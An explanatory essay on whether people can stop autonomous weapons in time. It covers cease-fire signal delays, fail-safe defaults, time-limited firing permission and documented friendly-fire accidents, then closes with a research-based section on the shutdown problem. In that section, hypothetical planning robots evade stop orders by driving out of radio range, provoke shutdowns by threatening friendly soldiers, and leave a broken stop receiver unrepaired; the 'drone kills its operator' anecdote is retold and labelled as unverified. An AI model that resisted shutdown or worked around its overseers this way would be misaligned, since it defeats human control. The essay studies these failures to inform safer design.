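Under Nayak and colleagues' illustrative settings, if the target most likely to be civilian has an 85% chance of being so, the weapon needs an overall score of 0.875 and an override score of at least 0.93. A weapon that scores 0.60 on override and perfectly on everything else still averages 0.88, which is enough to pass overall. Nayak and colleagues therefore also check each score separately. This is sensible, because excellent records and thorough testing do not help an officer who cannot get a command through to the weapon.

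### Too late by two seconds

Even if all six links work, they can take too long. The Phalanx fires 75 rounds a second, so a two-second delay between the order and the last shot means another 150 rounds, about a tenth of its magazine. An eight-second delay, which reportedly happened with some commands to early versions of SWORDS, would mean another 600.

A bullet passes its point of no return when it leaves the barrel, while a guided munition passes it later, at a distance from the target that depends on the munition's speed. Suppose a loitering munition is diving at 185 kilometres an hour, or about 51 metres a second. The operator needs four seconds to notice a child and press the button, and the signal and the turn take another two. The munition covers about 310 metres in those six seconds. If the child appears when it is 400 metres away, the operator can save her, but at 200 metres the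 operator can't, even with a perfect radio link. A missile at 300 metres a second would cover 1,800 metres in the same time.

Engineers can shorten the time the signal takes much more easily than the time the operator takes. A signed order to stop might take 600 bits, which a 1990s dial-up modem, at 56,000 bits a second, could carry in about a hundredth of a second. CNAS's *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015) says a human would need a link of about that capacity to approve newly found targets.

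Short messages also help against jamming. A transmitter that sends fewer bits per second can put more energy into each one, which makes them harder to jam, and it can repeat the whole order many times. If each copy has a 90% chance of arriving and the losses are independent, at least one of three copies will arrive 99.9% of the time. But a jammer that transmits continuously will block all three. Even so, an order to stop may still reach a robot when the army can no longer receive the robot's video.

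### A thousand robots

At the start of a truce, every robot has to stop firing, because a single one that continues may restart the fighting. Suppose an army has 1,000 robots, and each has an independent 99.9% chance of obeying the order. The chance that at least one continues is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%.

To get that figure below 1%, each robot could fail no more than about once in 100,000 stop orders. By the rule of three, showing this takes about 300,000 trials without a failure. Trials of a stop order are quick and need no targets. At ten seconds each, one robot could complete them in 35 days, and 100 robots could finish in under nine hours. But trials on a quiet training ground would be weak evidence of how the robots would behave in a battle with jammers, so the army would need many trials under jamming too.

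Firlej and Taeihagh distinguish direct control, such as an operator's power to override a machine, from indirect control, which depends on how far people can trust the machine's performance. A stop button needs both, because the operator cannot know how much direct control it gives until someone has tested it thoroughly.

These calculations assume that the robots fail independently, but identical robots often don't, because they may all have the same software, batteries and radio. Suppose the robots can fail only through a faulty software update, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that this makes the whole fleet ignore the order. Each robot still stops with a probability of 99.9%, and the average number that continue is still one. The chance that at least one continues falls from 63% to 0.1%, but when that happens, all 1,000 continue. With independent failures, the chance that ten or more continue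 is about one in nine million.

Assuming that robots fail independently therefore overestimates the chance that a few will fail and greatly underestimates the chance that many will fail together. An army can cope with one robot that keeps firing, perhaps by sending soldiers to destroy it, but probably not with 1,000. Installing updates on a few robots first, and using two different makes of receiver, would reduce the chance that one fault affects every robot.

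### When contact is lost

A robot whose radio has failed cannot receive orders, so someone must decide in advance what it will do. Civilian rules often assume that stopping is safe. The European Union's AI Act, in a passage that Nayak and colleagues quote, requires certain high-risk systems to have a "stop" button or similar means of bringing them to a halt "in a safe state". That law does not cover military weapons, and a safe state is harder to define for an armed robot. A factory robot can stop where it is, but an armed drone that switches off its engine will fall on whatever is below.

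The main options are these:

| Default | What the robot does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | Carries on attacking under its last orders | Nobody can tell it that the situation has changed |
| Hold | Waits and starts no attack | The enemy captures it, or an aircraft runs out of fuel |
| Return | Goes to a set place without attacking | It gets lost, or leads the enemy to its base |
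| Disarm | Disables its weapon until a person resets it | A brief radio fault puts it out of the battle |

Designers can combine them. A drone might circle for one minute in case the link comes back, then fly home and disarm itself before it lands among its own soldiers.

American air-defence units keep operating when they lose voice, data link and chat. The 2022 manual calls this autonomous operations, in which the unit makes its own decisions under the latest rules of engagement. The 2020 manual adds that the unit's commander then bears full responsibility for what the unit does or fails to do. If the last status was "weapons hold", the unit may fire only in self-defence.

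This is reasonable for soldiers, who can see that an aircraft has lowered its landing gear or that the war around them seems to have ended. It is much riskier for a robot, which may keep applying rules that no longer fit the situation. Firlej and Taeihagh describe a more cautious default in the 2012 American directive, under which a weapon that cannot complete an attack as its operator intended should end the attack or ask for more instructions, but a robot without a link cannot ask for them.

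The choice also depends on where the robot is. A gun that defends an empty stretch of sea against missiles might reasonably keep firing. For a robot in a town, the army should choose one of the defaults that end its attacks, even though this will sometimes mean losing the robot.

### Permission that runs out

A robot cannot easily tell when it has lost contact, because it receives nothing both when a jammer is blocking its orders and when nobody has sent any. Time-limited authority solves this problem by giving the robot permission to fire for only *T* seconds at a time. If a human doesn't renew the permission, it lapses and the robot must stop firing, whatever the reason for the silence.

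If the link fails, the robot starts no new attack more than *T* seconds after the last renewal. An attack that began just before the deadline may take a further *D* seconds to finish, so the last possible harm comes at

*T* + *D*

after the last renewal. With a permission of 60 seconds and a dive of 20, people on the ground could still die 80 seconds after the army lost contact. The army can shorten this by forbidding any attack that the robot could not complete before its permission runs out.

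The time limit on permission to fire should start when the human grants the permission. If it started when the message arrived, an enemy who delayed the message by an hour could make the robot fire up to an hour too late.

A short *T* is safer but causes more false stops. Suppose the operator's station sends a renewal every ten seconds for as long as the operator keeps approving the mission, and one renewal in ten fails to arrive. If each permission lasts for a *T* of 35 seconds, it lapses only when three renewals in a row fail, which happens about eight times a day. If *T* is 65 seconds, six in a row have to fail, which happens about once in four months. The longer *T* makes accidental stops rare, but it also means a robot that has really lost contact can go on starting attacks for half a minute longer.

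However, the station must not send the renewals entirely by itself. If it did, the robot would keep its permission even after the operator fell asleep or died. Trains have long guarded against this with a pedal or handle that the driver must keep working, or the train brakes. But a person who has to press a button every ten seconds will soon do it without thinking, so an army might require a real decision every ten minutes and let the computer handle the renewals in between.

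The enemy can exploit this arrangement by jamming the link for longer than *T*, which ends the robot's mission or at least suspends it until the jamming stops. An army that faces constant jamming, as both sides do in Ukraine, will be tempted to set *T* to several hours. That would remove most of the benefit, because a robot with permission for three hours can attack people who surrendered two hours ago.

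Time-limited authority also makes forged orders to stop somewhat less valuable to the enemy, who could achieve much the same by jamming. Forgery would still be more convenient, because a jammer has to keep transmitting, which reveals its position, while a forged order takes a fraction of a second to send.

Whether losing a mission is acceptable depends on what the robot was doing. If it was hunting for supply trucks, the trucks get away, but if it was protecting a field hospital from drones, patients may die. The army could give the hospital's robot long-lasting permission to shoot at drones and very brief permission, or none, to shoot at people.

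### A separate path for the order to stop

A fault somewhere in the millions of lines of software that selects targets could make it freeze while the gun is firing. If the same software also handles orders to stop, the fault would prevent a cease-fire order from working.

Engineers can avoid this by putting a relay in the firing circuit. A relay is a switch that stays closed only while a small electric current flows through its coil. A separate receiver, with its own battery and antenna, supplies the current only while the robot has permission to fire. The relay opens if an order to stop arrives, the permission lapses, the battery dies or someone cuts the wire. The gun then cannot fire, whatever the targeting computer does. Most faults in this part of the robot therefore stop the gun.

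The cease-fire receiver needs only a few rules, and an engineer can test every combination of them. Even an intelligent robot can have a simple stop, because the relay does not depend on the robot's classifier, which may be impossible to check case by case.

Relays can fail too, because a surge of current may weld the contacts together and keep the circuit closed. Two relays in series would help, since either can break the circuit. If each sticks once in 1,000 times and they fail independently, both stick once in a million times. But each added relay is another part that can fail and stop the gun from firing when the army needs it.

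Backups are where the assumption of independence does the most damage. Suppose a robot has two ways to stop, and each fails once in 100 times. If the failures are independent, both fail once in 10,000 times. Now suppose that a tenth of each one's failures come from something that disables both, such as a flooded compartment. The chance that both fail is then

0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 ≈ 0.0011

or about once in 900 times. The backup is still worth having, but it is about 11 times less reliable than the simple multiplication suggests.

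The 2020 Army manual tells units to plan a primary, an alternate, a contingency and an emergency means of communication, and the alternate or contingency means must not rely on the primary. For a robot, this could mean a satellite link as well as a ground radio. A second radio on the same frequency would be of little use, because one jammer could block both.

CNAS points out that crews can also physically disable a nearby defensive system if it stops responding to commands from its software. A sailor can cut the power to a ship's gun, for example, but not to a drone 50 kilometres away.

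A relay can keep a flying munition's warhead from exploding, but the munition still has to come down somewhere. Steering it into an empty field requires working guidance, so this part of the stop mechanism can't be fully separate from the rest of the machine.

### Simple weapons that cannot stop

A fixed programme makes some of this easier. Its designers can connect the order to stop directly to the trigger, so obedience doesn't depend on a learned system interpreting the order correctly. A fixed programme also has no goal that stopping would interfere with, whereas a more intelligent robot might.

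The other links in the cease-fire chain are no more reliable with a simple robot than with an intelligent one. With either, the officer may be looking the other way, the enemy may be jamming the radio, or the relay may stick.

Intelligence could even help with one link, because a robot that understood speech and gestures could obey a soldier who shouted "cease fire" beside it when its radio failed. A simple robot recognises only the signals its designers gave it, so it would not respond to the shout. An enemy's shout could also stop the intelligent robot, and the army would have to decide how much that mattered. Spoken orders still seem worth considering as an extra way to stop robots that work among their own soldiers, in addition to the radio and the relay.

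The simplest weapons are often impossible to stop. Landmines and the Harpy that Scharre and Horowitz describe cannot receive orders, so the army has to set any limit beforehand. Some mines destroy or deactivate themselves after a fixed time, which is a crude form of time-limited authority that nobody can renew or cut short. If the two sides agree on a ceasefire at noon and the mines have timers set for midnight, the mines can still kill people for another 12 hours.

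## Have people been able to stop automatic weapons in time?

Weapons that can fire automatically have killed people on their own side several times since the 1980s, sometimes when operators had controls that could have prevented the shot. The two best-documented cases happened during the 2003 invasion of Iraq and involved the Patriot, an American air-defence system.

A Patriot battery consists of a radar, a control station and several missile launchers. Like most air defence systems, it has a semi-automatic mode, with a human in the loop, and an automatic mode, with a human on the loop. In *Patriot Wars*, the Army psychologist John Hawley (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft also fly and mistakes are much easier to make. The Army first fielded it in 1984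 with guidance not to use automatic mode. This changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraqi ballistic missiles left crews too little time to manage each shot.

### One minute over Kuwait

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew below saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, appear on their screen. It seemed to be coming straight at them. The battery sent the radio challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply. The crew fired, and their missile killed both airmen.

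The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry. Neither they nor the airmen knew that the Tornado's transponder had a fault. The Patriot's computer identified anti-radiation missiles using criteria broad enough to cover models from around the world, and the descending Tornado met them. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and had limited information about other air traffic.

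The crew could have prevented the deaths by waiting. The inquiry concluded that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The rules also allowed them to fire in self-defence, and DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators found no negligence.

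### An order that left the automatic mode on

After this, commanders had the Patriot batteries put their launchers on standby rather than ordering them to stand down, apparently because they wanted a second check before any shot. The computers stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready". Commanders barred fully automatic launcher modes only after the second accident, according to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*.

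Other warnings came in between. CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?* quotes an Army report that Patriots in various parts of the war zone were detecting ballistic missiles that did not exist. A few days after the Tornado's loss, an American F-16 pilot got an alert that a radar was targeting him, fired at it, and hit a Patriot battery.

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White of the US Navy was flying his F/A-18 from central Iraq back to an aircraft carrier. According to the official summary in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), a Patriot battery mistook the plane for an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which made the same mistake. Then a second battery also reported a missile and concluded that it was heading for them. Each report made the operators more confident. But both batteries had the same type of equipment, so the second report was weaker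 confirmation than it must have seemed.

According to the official summary, the command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. But according to Hawley, the officer in charge there said only "Bring your launchers to ready", intending to prepare for a possible shot. The officer either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. When a launcher became ready, the system fired. Hawley attributes the original radar track to electromagnetic interference, and thinks that the missile that killed White homed in on the F/A-18 after finding no ballistic missile at the expected location.

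If Hawley is right, every link in the chain that carries orders to the weapon worked, and the weapon still fired against the officer's intention. The commanders wanted a human decision before each shot, but they put the hold on the launchers and left the firing mode automatic. An order to get the launchers ready was therefore also an order to fire. The commanders kept the automatic mode because the semi-automatic one gives crews too little help against ballistic missiles.

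The order that stopped the Patriots came only after White's death. The Air Force, which had authority over them, forbade them to fire, even in self-defence, unless it specifically approved the shot. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly to get that approval, so Hawley considers that the order took the Patriots out of the fight. They launched nothing more during the invasion, and no more ballistic missiles came, so nobody learned what harm the ban might have done.

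### Why the crews trusted the screen

Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Vane was worried about what he saw as the operators' absolute trust in automation.

Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, identifies automation bias but puts much of the blame on decisions made years earlier. Tests had repeatedly shown that the Patriot misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training did not include this information. The training was mostly rote drills, and the Army often gave key posts to inexperienced people. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had focused on ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some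 of the skills needed to track everything else in the air.

CBS News reports that the Patriot had also shown friendly-fire problems in exercises in 1997, 2000 and 2002, when soldiers operated it with simulated missiles against real aircraft. In one exercise, a Patriot would have shot down a formation of four F-16s if its missiles had been real.

Laboratory experiments have found the same bias in people with no military training. For *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick asked students to watch the gauges in a simulated cockpit. Some students also had a computer aid that told them when something needed attention. The aid was usually right, but it failed to report a few problems. Students without the aid noticed 97% of these problems, while students with it noticed only 59%. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed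 the bad advice about 65% of the time, even though they knew the gauges were reliable.

Trained soldiers might do better than students, who had no lives at stake. But the students could check the computer by looking at a gauge, whereas the Patriot crews had little except the computer's own symbols to rely on.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks, but not a war in which nearly everything in the sky was friendly. It recommended giving operators more control. Hawley agrees that crews should question the system more, but warns that operators who intervene too much could be overwhelmed if many missiles arrive at once.

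The Army has since put incidents like those of 2003 into its training and taught crews to check the computer's classifications. In 2017 Hawley reported that similar mistakes still happened in tests, especially when events did not follow the script. He no longer knew what "adequately trained" meant for someone supervising such a system.

### The people who misread good data

People can also make a fatal mistake when the machine's measurements are correct. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board, according to Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines*. The ship had Aegis, a network of radars and computers that tracks aircraft, but it was Captain Will Rogers who ordered the launch of two missiles.

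Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, published as the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*, Fogarty found that the airliner was climbing slowly in a civilian corridor, but the crew believed it was descending towards them at the speed of a fighter. The missiles destroyed it nine miles from the ship. It was approaching at 360 knots, and an attacker at that speed would have reached the ship in about a minute and a half.

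The computer was partly at fault. It had changed the airliner's track number and given the old one, 4474, to a US Navy jet, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*. When Rogers asked about 4474, the crew replied that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet. *The Vicennes incident*, a Naval Postgraduate School study, examines this swap as one possible explanation for the confusion over whether the airliner was climbing.

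The captain of a nearby frigate, the Sides, saw on his own radar that the aircraft was climbing and correctly concluded that it was an airliner. He did not tell the crew of the Vincennes, who were misreading their more advanced Aegis system, because he assumed that it gave them a better picture than his.

Newer equipment has not ended such mistakes. In December 2024, the cruiser Gettysburg fired on US Navy jets over the Red Sea. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that investigators found that the data link that shared aircraft positions had failed repeatedly, and that some displays for identifying friendly aircraft were out of date or missing.

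### The Phalanx and the cloud of chaff

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, the American frigate Jarrett was sailing near the battleship Missouri off Kuwait. The Jarrett's crew had set its Phalanx gun to fire automatically. The crew of a British destroyer saw smoke on shore and warned of a missile. The Missouri then launched chaff, clouds of reflective material that confuse a missile's radar. The Phalanx locked onto the chaff and fired, and some of its rounds hit the Missouri, though nobody died.

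This version comes from The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video*, which says the smoke came from an oil well that Iraqi troops had blown up. Other accounts place the shooting during a real missile attack the same day. Either way, the gun was not shooting at a missile when it hit the Missouri.

The crew could in principle have stopped the gun, but hardly in time to matter. The Phalanx of that period fired 50 rounds a second. The ships were about two to three nautical miles apart, so the first rounds would have taken more than three seconds to arrive. A two-second burst would have been over before anybody on the Missouri could feel a hit and call for a cease-fire. The best chance to prevent the accident was to take the gun out of automatic mode before the Missouri launched its chaff.

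A similar accident happened in 1989, during an exercise off the American east coast. A Phalanx on the El Paso hit a target drone, then fired at it again as it fell towards the sea. The gun still classified the drone as a threat because its rules had no condition for recognising that a target was already beaten. Rounds struck the bridge of another ship, the Iwo Jima, and killed an officer.

### Less than a second at Lohatla

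On 12 October 2007, South African soldiers were practising with eight anti-aircraft guns at the Lohatla training ground. The guns stood in a line, 20 metres apart, and pointed the same way. The gun on the far right jammed, and technicians repaired it while the others kept firing. When its crew started again, the gun swung to the left and fired along the line, killing nine soldiers and injuring 15.

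The first press reports suggested that a computer had gone out of control. Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis (2007), in *9 killed in army horror*, wrote that a "computerised" gun had sprayed hundreds of shells until its magazines were empty, while an officer tried in vain to stop it. But the defence minister, Lekota (2007), told parliament in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* that the crews had set the guns to manual, aimed them at ground targets and clamped the barrels. One barrel had fired 15 to 20 shots in under a second.

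Other reports of the minister's statements give different figures. Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) says the burst lasted an eighth of a second, while Engelbrecht's *Software acquitted* (2008) mentions eight shells in two seconds. Even two seconds would have given a soldier almost no time to understand what was happening and reach a switch.

The army's board of inquiry blamed a mechanical failure between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun. *Lekota* (Semono, 2008) reports that ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins. A pin had also failed on a gun in another country, but the manufacturer had not told South Africa. Richard Young, a defence technology specialist whom Engelbrecht interviewed, thought there had been negligence as well. He believed the gun lacked its end-stops, which physically block it from turning too far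 and cut its power.

Outsiders cannot easily settle this disagreement because the full report was still unpublished under a later minister, according to Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha report*. But if Young is right, a piece of metal could have prevented the deaths, even though no supervisor had time to step in.

### Calling off an attack after launch

People can sometimes stop an attack even after the weapon has left the launcher. Patriot operators can abort a missile in flight, and an Army board concluded that the officer in charge should have aborted the one that killed White. The board recommended a reprimand. Hawley calls this judgment hindsight bias, because the crew believed they were shooting at a ballistic missile. They also had very little time. White's father told CBS News that, according to the Navy, it was probably all over within four seconds.

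Crews of drones and aircraft have a better chance with laser-guided missiles. The crew points a laser at the target, and the missile steers towards the reflected light. If a civilian walks into view, the crew can move the laser to a patch of empty ground, and the missile will follow it there. Crews call this "shifting cold".

This works because the weapon depends on a person until the end of its flight. Someone is already watching the target, and the crew stops the attack with the same laser that guides the weapon. A missile that finds its own target doesn't need this guidance, so its designers have to add a separate way to call it off. Even with a laser, the crew can't stop the attack after a certain point.

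### How often do these accidents happen?

For most of these weapons, nobody outside the armed forces can say how often people have stopped them in time. CNAS notes that militaries have used supervised automatic defences for decades, but the cases described here are known because they ended in accidents. They are not enough to calculate a failure rate, which would also require knowing how many hours the weapons were switched on and how many wrong shots operators prevented.

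The Patriot in 2003 is a partial exception. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in the 30 days of the invasion, and Patriots shot down two of the aircraft, or one per 20,500 missions. The rate is much higher as a share of Patriot engagements. Hawley counts only 11 engagements by American Patriots, and two of them, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. With so few engagements, the long-run share could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 52%.

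Both figures are correct, but the first would matter more to a pilot and the second to an officer deciding whether to approve a shot. There were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile the Patriots engaged, so even a tiny error rate per flight could produce a large share of wrong shots.

None of these weapons could learn or make plans, but their simplicity did not ensure that anybody could stop them in time.

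The same Patriots also engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of those missiles caused damage or deaths. Keeping an automatic weapon from firing can be deadly too. In May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft fired two missiles at the American frigate Stark in the Persian Gulf. The ship had a Phalanx, but the crew had left it on standby because they did not expect an attack. Both missiles hit, and 37 sailors died.

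## Does more intelligence make a robot harder to stop?

None of the automatic weapons in the accidents described so far had a reason of its own to keep firing. A robot that plans might have one, so it can fail to stop in two ways. A jammed radio, a misread message or a welded relay may keep the order from getting through, or the robot may receive the order correctly but calculate that carrying on ranks above obeying.

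A robot running a fixed programme has no goals, so it can fail to obey a stop order only by missing it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, consider it straightforward to program a simple agent to shut down at the press of a button. They expect trouble when an agent has enough autonomy and general intelligence to consider disabling the shutdown code, blocking the button, talking people out of pressing it, or building new agents that have no button. *The Law of Stop* (2026), on the governance of AI agents, makes a similar distinction, on the grounds that ordinary machines cannot model their own stop mechanism and act to defeat it.

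Planning, the search for the actions with the best score, is the kind of intelligence that can make a robot harder to stop. Better recognition alone does not have this effect. A classifier that tells tanks from buses with 99.9% accuracy takes in a picture and returns a label, and it is as easy to switch off as a bad classifier.

### One point per target

Suppose an army sends a robot to destroy ten enemy guns and programs it to choose the plan that earns the most points, with one point for each gun destroyed. After it destroys the fourth gun, the two sides agree on a truce and an officer orders it to cease fire. The robot would finish with 4 points if it stopped and 10 if it destroyed the remaining guns. The score doesn't account for the truce, so the robot chooses to carry on.

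A robot does not have to fear death to resist being switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a remark by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of its co-authors, that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Almost any goal, however harmless, is easier for a robot to achieve if it is still running.

An engineer could wire the robot so that it always stops when an order arrives. But the planner can act before then. Suppose it predicts a 50% chance that an order will come after the fourth gun. If it stays in radio contact, it can expect

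0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 7

points. If it first drives behind a hill that blocks the radio, and the detour costs it one gun, it can expect 9. It therefore drives behind the hill, and to the officer this looks like an ordinary choice of route.

This result holds only if the score keeps growing after the order, the planner's model of the world includes how orders reach it, and at least one of its possible actions affects whether they do. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) makes a related criticism of the general argument that intelligent machines will protect themselves. Staying switched on may help with one goal, but an agent may have other goals, such as respecting what people want, that count against it. That is a fair point about machines with many goals, but the robot in this example has only one.

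### Taking points off for disobedience

A penalty for firing after an order to stop works only if the robot receives the order. If the penalty is 20 points, carrying on is worth 10 − 20 = −10, so the robot stops. But behind the hill it receives no order and breaks no rule, so that plan is still worth 9. The engineer can add a penalty for driving behind hills, but the planner may then find that a route through a tunnel works just as well.

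Soares and colleagues object that penalties leave the original incentive in place and lead the planner to search for methods that the definition of the offence does not cover. They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to compete with the heating coil.

A penalty can also be too small. If there are 40 guns, carrying on after the order earns 40 − 20 = 20 points, compared with 4 for stopping. A large enough mission can outweigh any fixed penalty. *The Law of Stop* cites a 2025 paper by Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, who hold that the loss from evading shutdown should be infinitely larger than any gain from the task.

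A well-known story about a US Air Force drone follows the same pattern. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told it at a London conference, according to Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* (2023). Hamilton said that in a simulation, a drone was assigned to destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, with a human operator giving the final "go" or "no-go". Training had rewarded the drone for destroying the sites, so it attacked the operator, whose refusals were stopping it. The trainers then penalized it for killing the operator, and it instead destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

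The Air Force denied running any such simulation, and Hamilton said he "misspoke". PolitiFact reports that the Royal Aeronautical Society, which had published his remarks, corrected them on 2 June 2023 and described the story as a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military. Hamilton still considered the outcome plausible. The story illustrates the argument against penalties, but it is not evidence that any drone has behaved this way.

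It also assumes a poor design. Destroying the tower helps the drone only if it is allowed to fire without a signal. If it needs a new "go" for each attack, or has the time-limited authority described earlier, it must soon stop attacking once the tower falls. A planner under these rules has a reason to keep the link open, but it also has a reason to win the operator's approval by any means that works, such as sending only the pictures that show no civilians.

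### Giving points for stopping

The engineer could instead change the scoring so that, after an order to stop, further guns earn nothing and the robot receives a bonus of *B* points for stopping. Once the order arrives, the robot will obey, because only stopping earns points. Before it arrives, however, the planner compares a score of 4 + *B* if an order comes to a score of 10 if none does.

With a bonus of 2, being stopped is worth only 6, so the robot still gains by driving behind the hill. A bonus of 10 raises that value to 14, so the robot gains by provoking an order to stop, which it could probably do by aiming its gun at friendly soldiers. Soares and colleagues prove both results in a simple model, and warn that an agent with too large a bonus might deliberately cause harm to get somebody to press its stop button.

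Only a bonus of exactly 6 removes both incentives, and the correct figure keeps changing. If the robot discovers ten more guns, the bonus has to rise to 16. If it has enough ammunition for just one more gun, the bonus has to fall to 1.

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes giving an AI the goal of being shut down. If such an AI learned to escape human control, it would shut itself down. The paper argues that the danger of the AI manipulating people into shutting it down is not so serious. The danger seems greater for a weapon, because shooting at its own side would be an effective way to make people switch it off.

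### What corrigibility requires

Soares and colleagues wanted an agent that has no incentive to resist in the first place. They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists correction from outside, and this includes at least four things:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, people's attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons if they break, or at least tells the programmers.
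4. It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems.

They add that an agent with a shutdown button should not cause anyone to press it, and should otherwise do its job. The last condition rules out a robot that is easy to stop only because it never does anything.

These conditions go beyond obeying orders. A robot whose cease-fire receiver has broken can obey every order it receives and still be impossible to stop, so a corrigible robot has to report the fault. If it launches smaller drones, they have to stop too. A robot that refuses to attack on moral grounds can still be corrigible if it lets people stop and change it.

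### Compensating the robot for being stopped

Utility indifference, which Soares and colleagues credit to their co-author Stuart Armstrong, adjusts the bonus automatically. According to Arbital's *Utility indifference*, the aim is an AI with an incentive to keep its switch working but no incentive to prevent or cause its use.

For each plan *a*, let *N*(*a*) be the score the robot expects if no order to stop comes, and *S*(*a*) the score it expects for its behaviour if one does. When the order comes, the robot also receives a correction

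*f*(*a*) = *N*(*a*) − *S*(*a*)

so its total is *S*(*a*) + *f*(*a*) = *N*(*a*). It expects the same score whether or not anyone stops it. Driving behind the hill now costs the robot one gun and gains it nothing, so it stays in contact. When the order arrives, the correction is the same whatever the robot does next, so it still earns most by stopping properly.

But the correction also removes any reason for the robot to keep its cease-fire receiver working. Suppose a shell damages the receiver, and repairing it would take as long as destroying one gun. If no order comes, the robot earns 9 points with the repair and 10 without it. With the correction, it earns the same totals if an order does come. Because *S*(*a*) cancels out, the robot leaves the receiver broken, however low a score the designers gave to a failure to stop. Soares and colleagues prove that such an agent will not give up even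 a fraction of a point to make sure that new machines it builds obey orders to stop.

They also found a stranger fault, in which the agent plans as if nobody will ever press the button. Suppose it earns 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, it expects 5 points. But it could build an arm that presses its own button on tails. The button would then stay unpressed only on heads, so *N* would be 10, and the correction would give the agent 10 points on tails too. The agent therefore builds the arm. A combat robot with this scoring might arrange for its own side to stop it whenever a mission went badly.

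Carey and Everitt (2023) described a later version, causal indifference, in *Human Control*. It gives an agent reasons to prepare for a stop order and to avoid building helpers that ignore one, but no reason to keep the human properly informed. They concluded that nobody had yet devised an algorithm that makes a system accept correction across a range of plausible toy examples.

Carey and Everitt also point out that an agent can avoid orders to stop, without disobeying any, by making itself indispensable. If a robot has become the only defence of a field hospital, a careful commander will not stop it, even if it is behaving badly elsewhere. They therefore add a condition that shutting the agent down should not leave people worse off.

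A more recent method, by Cullen and colleagues, trains agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. Thorstad reports that it worked almost perfectly in small grid games where agents collected coins, but objects that an agent with no such preference may pass up a lot of useful work. An army might accept that drawback in a weapon more readily than a company would in an office assistant.

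### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a robot that tries to do whatever is best for a human but does not know for certain what that is. An order to stop then gives the robot useful evidence that it was about to make a mistake.

The robot has three options. It can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide. Suppose the action is an attack on a truck. With probability 0.9 the truck carries ammunition and the attack is worth +10. With probability 0.1 it carries refugees and the attack is worth −40. Switching off is worth 0, and acting at once is worth

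0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−40) = 5

A human who judges perfectly would allow every good attack and stop every bad one, so deferring is worth

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

The robot gains 4 points by its own measure from leaving the off switch alone, with no added bonus or penalty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to such a human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action might be good or bad.

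Real officers make mistakes. If the human gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whether the attack is good or bad, deferring is worth

0.9 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.1 × 40 × *e* = 9 − 13*e*

At an error rate of 20%, this comes to 6.4, which is still better than acting at once. At 40% it is only 3.8, so the robot does better to attack without asking. The two options are equally good at an error rate of about 31%.

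The robot's confidence matters just as much. The table compares this robot with one that is 99% sure that the truck carries ammunition:

| | Robot 90% sure | Robot 99% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Acting at once | 5 | 9.5 |
| Deferring, human never errs | 9 | 9.9 |
| Deferring, human errs 20% of the time | 6.4 | 7.8 |
| Deferring, human errs 40% of the time | 3.8 | 5.8 |

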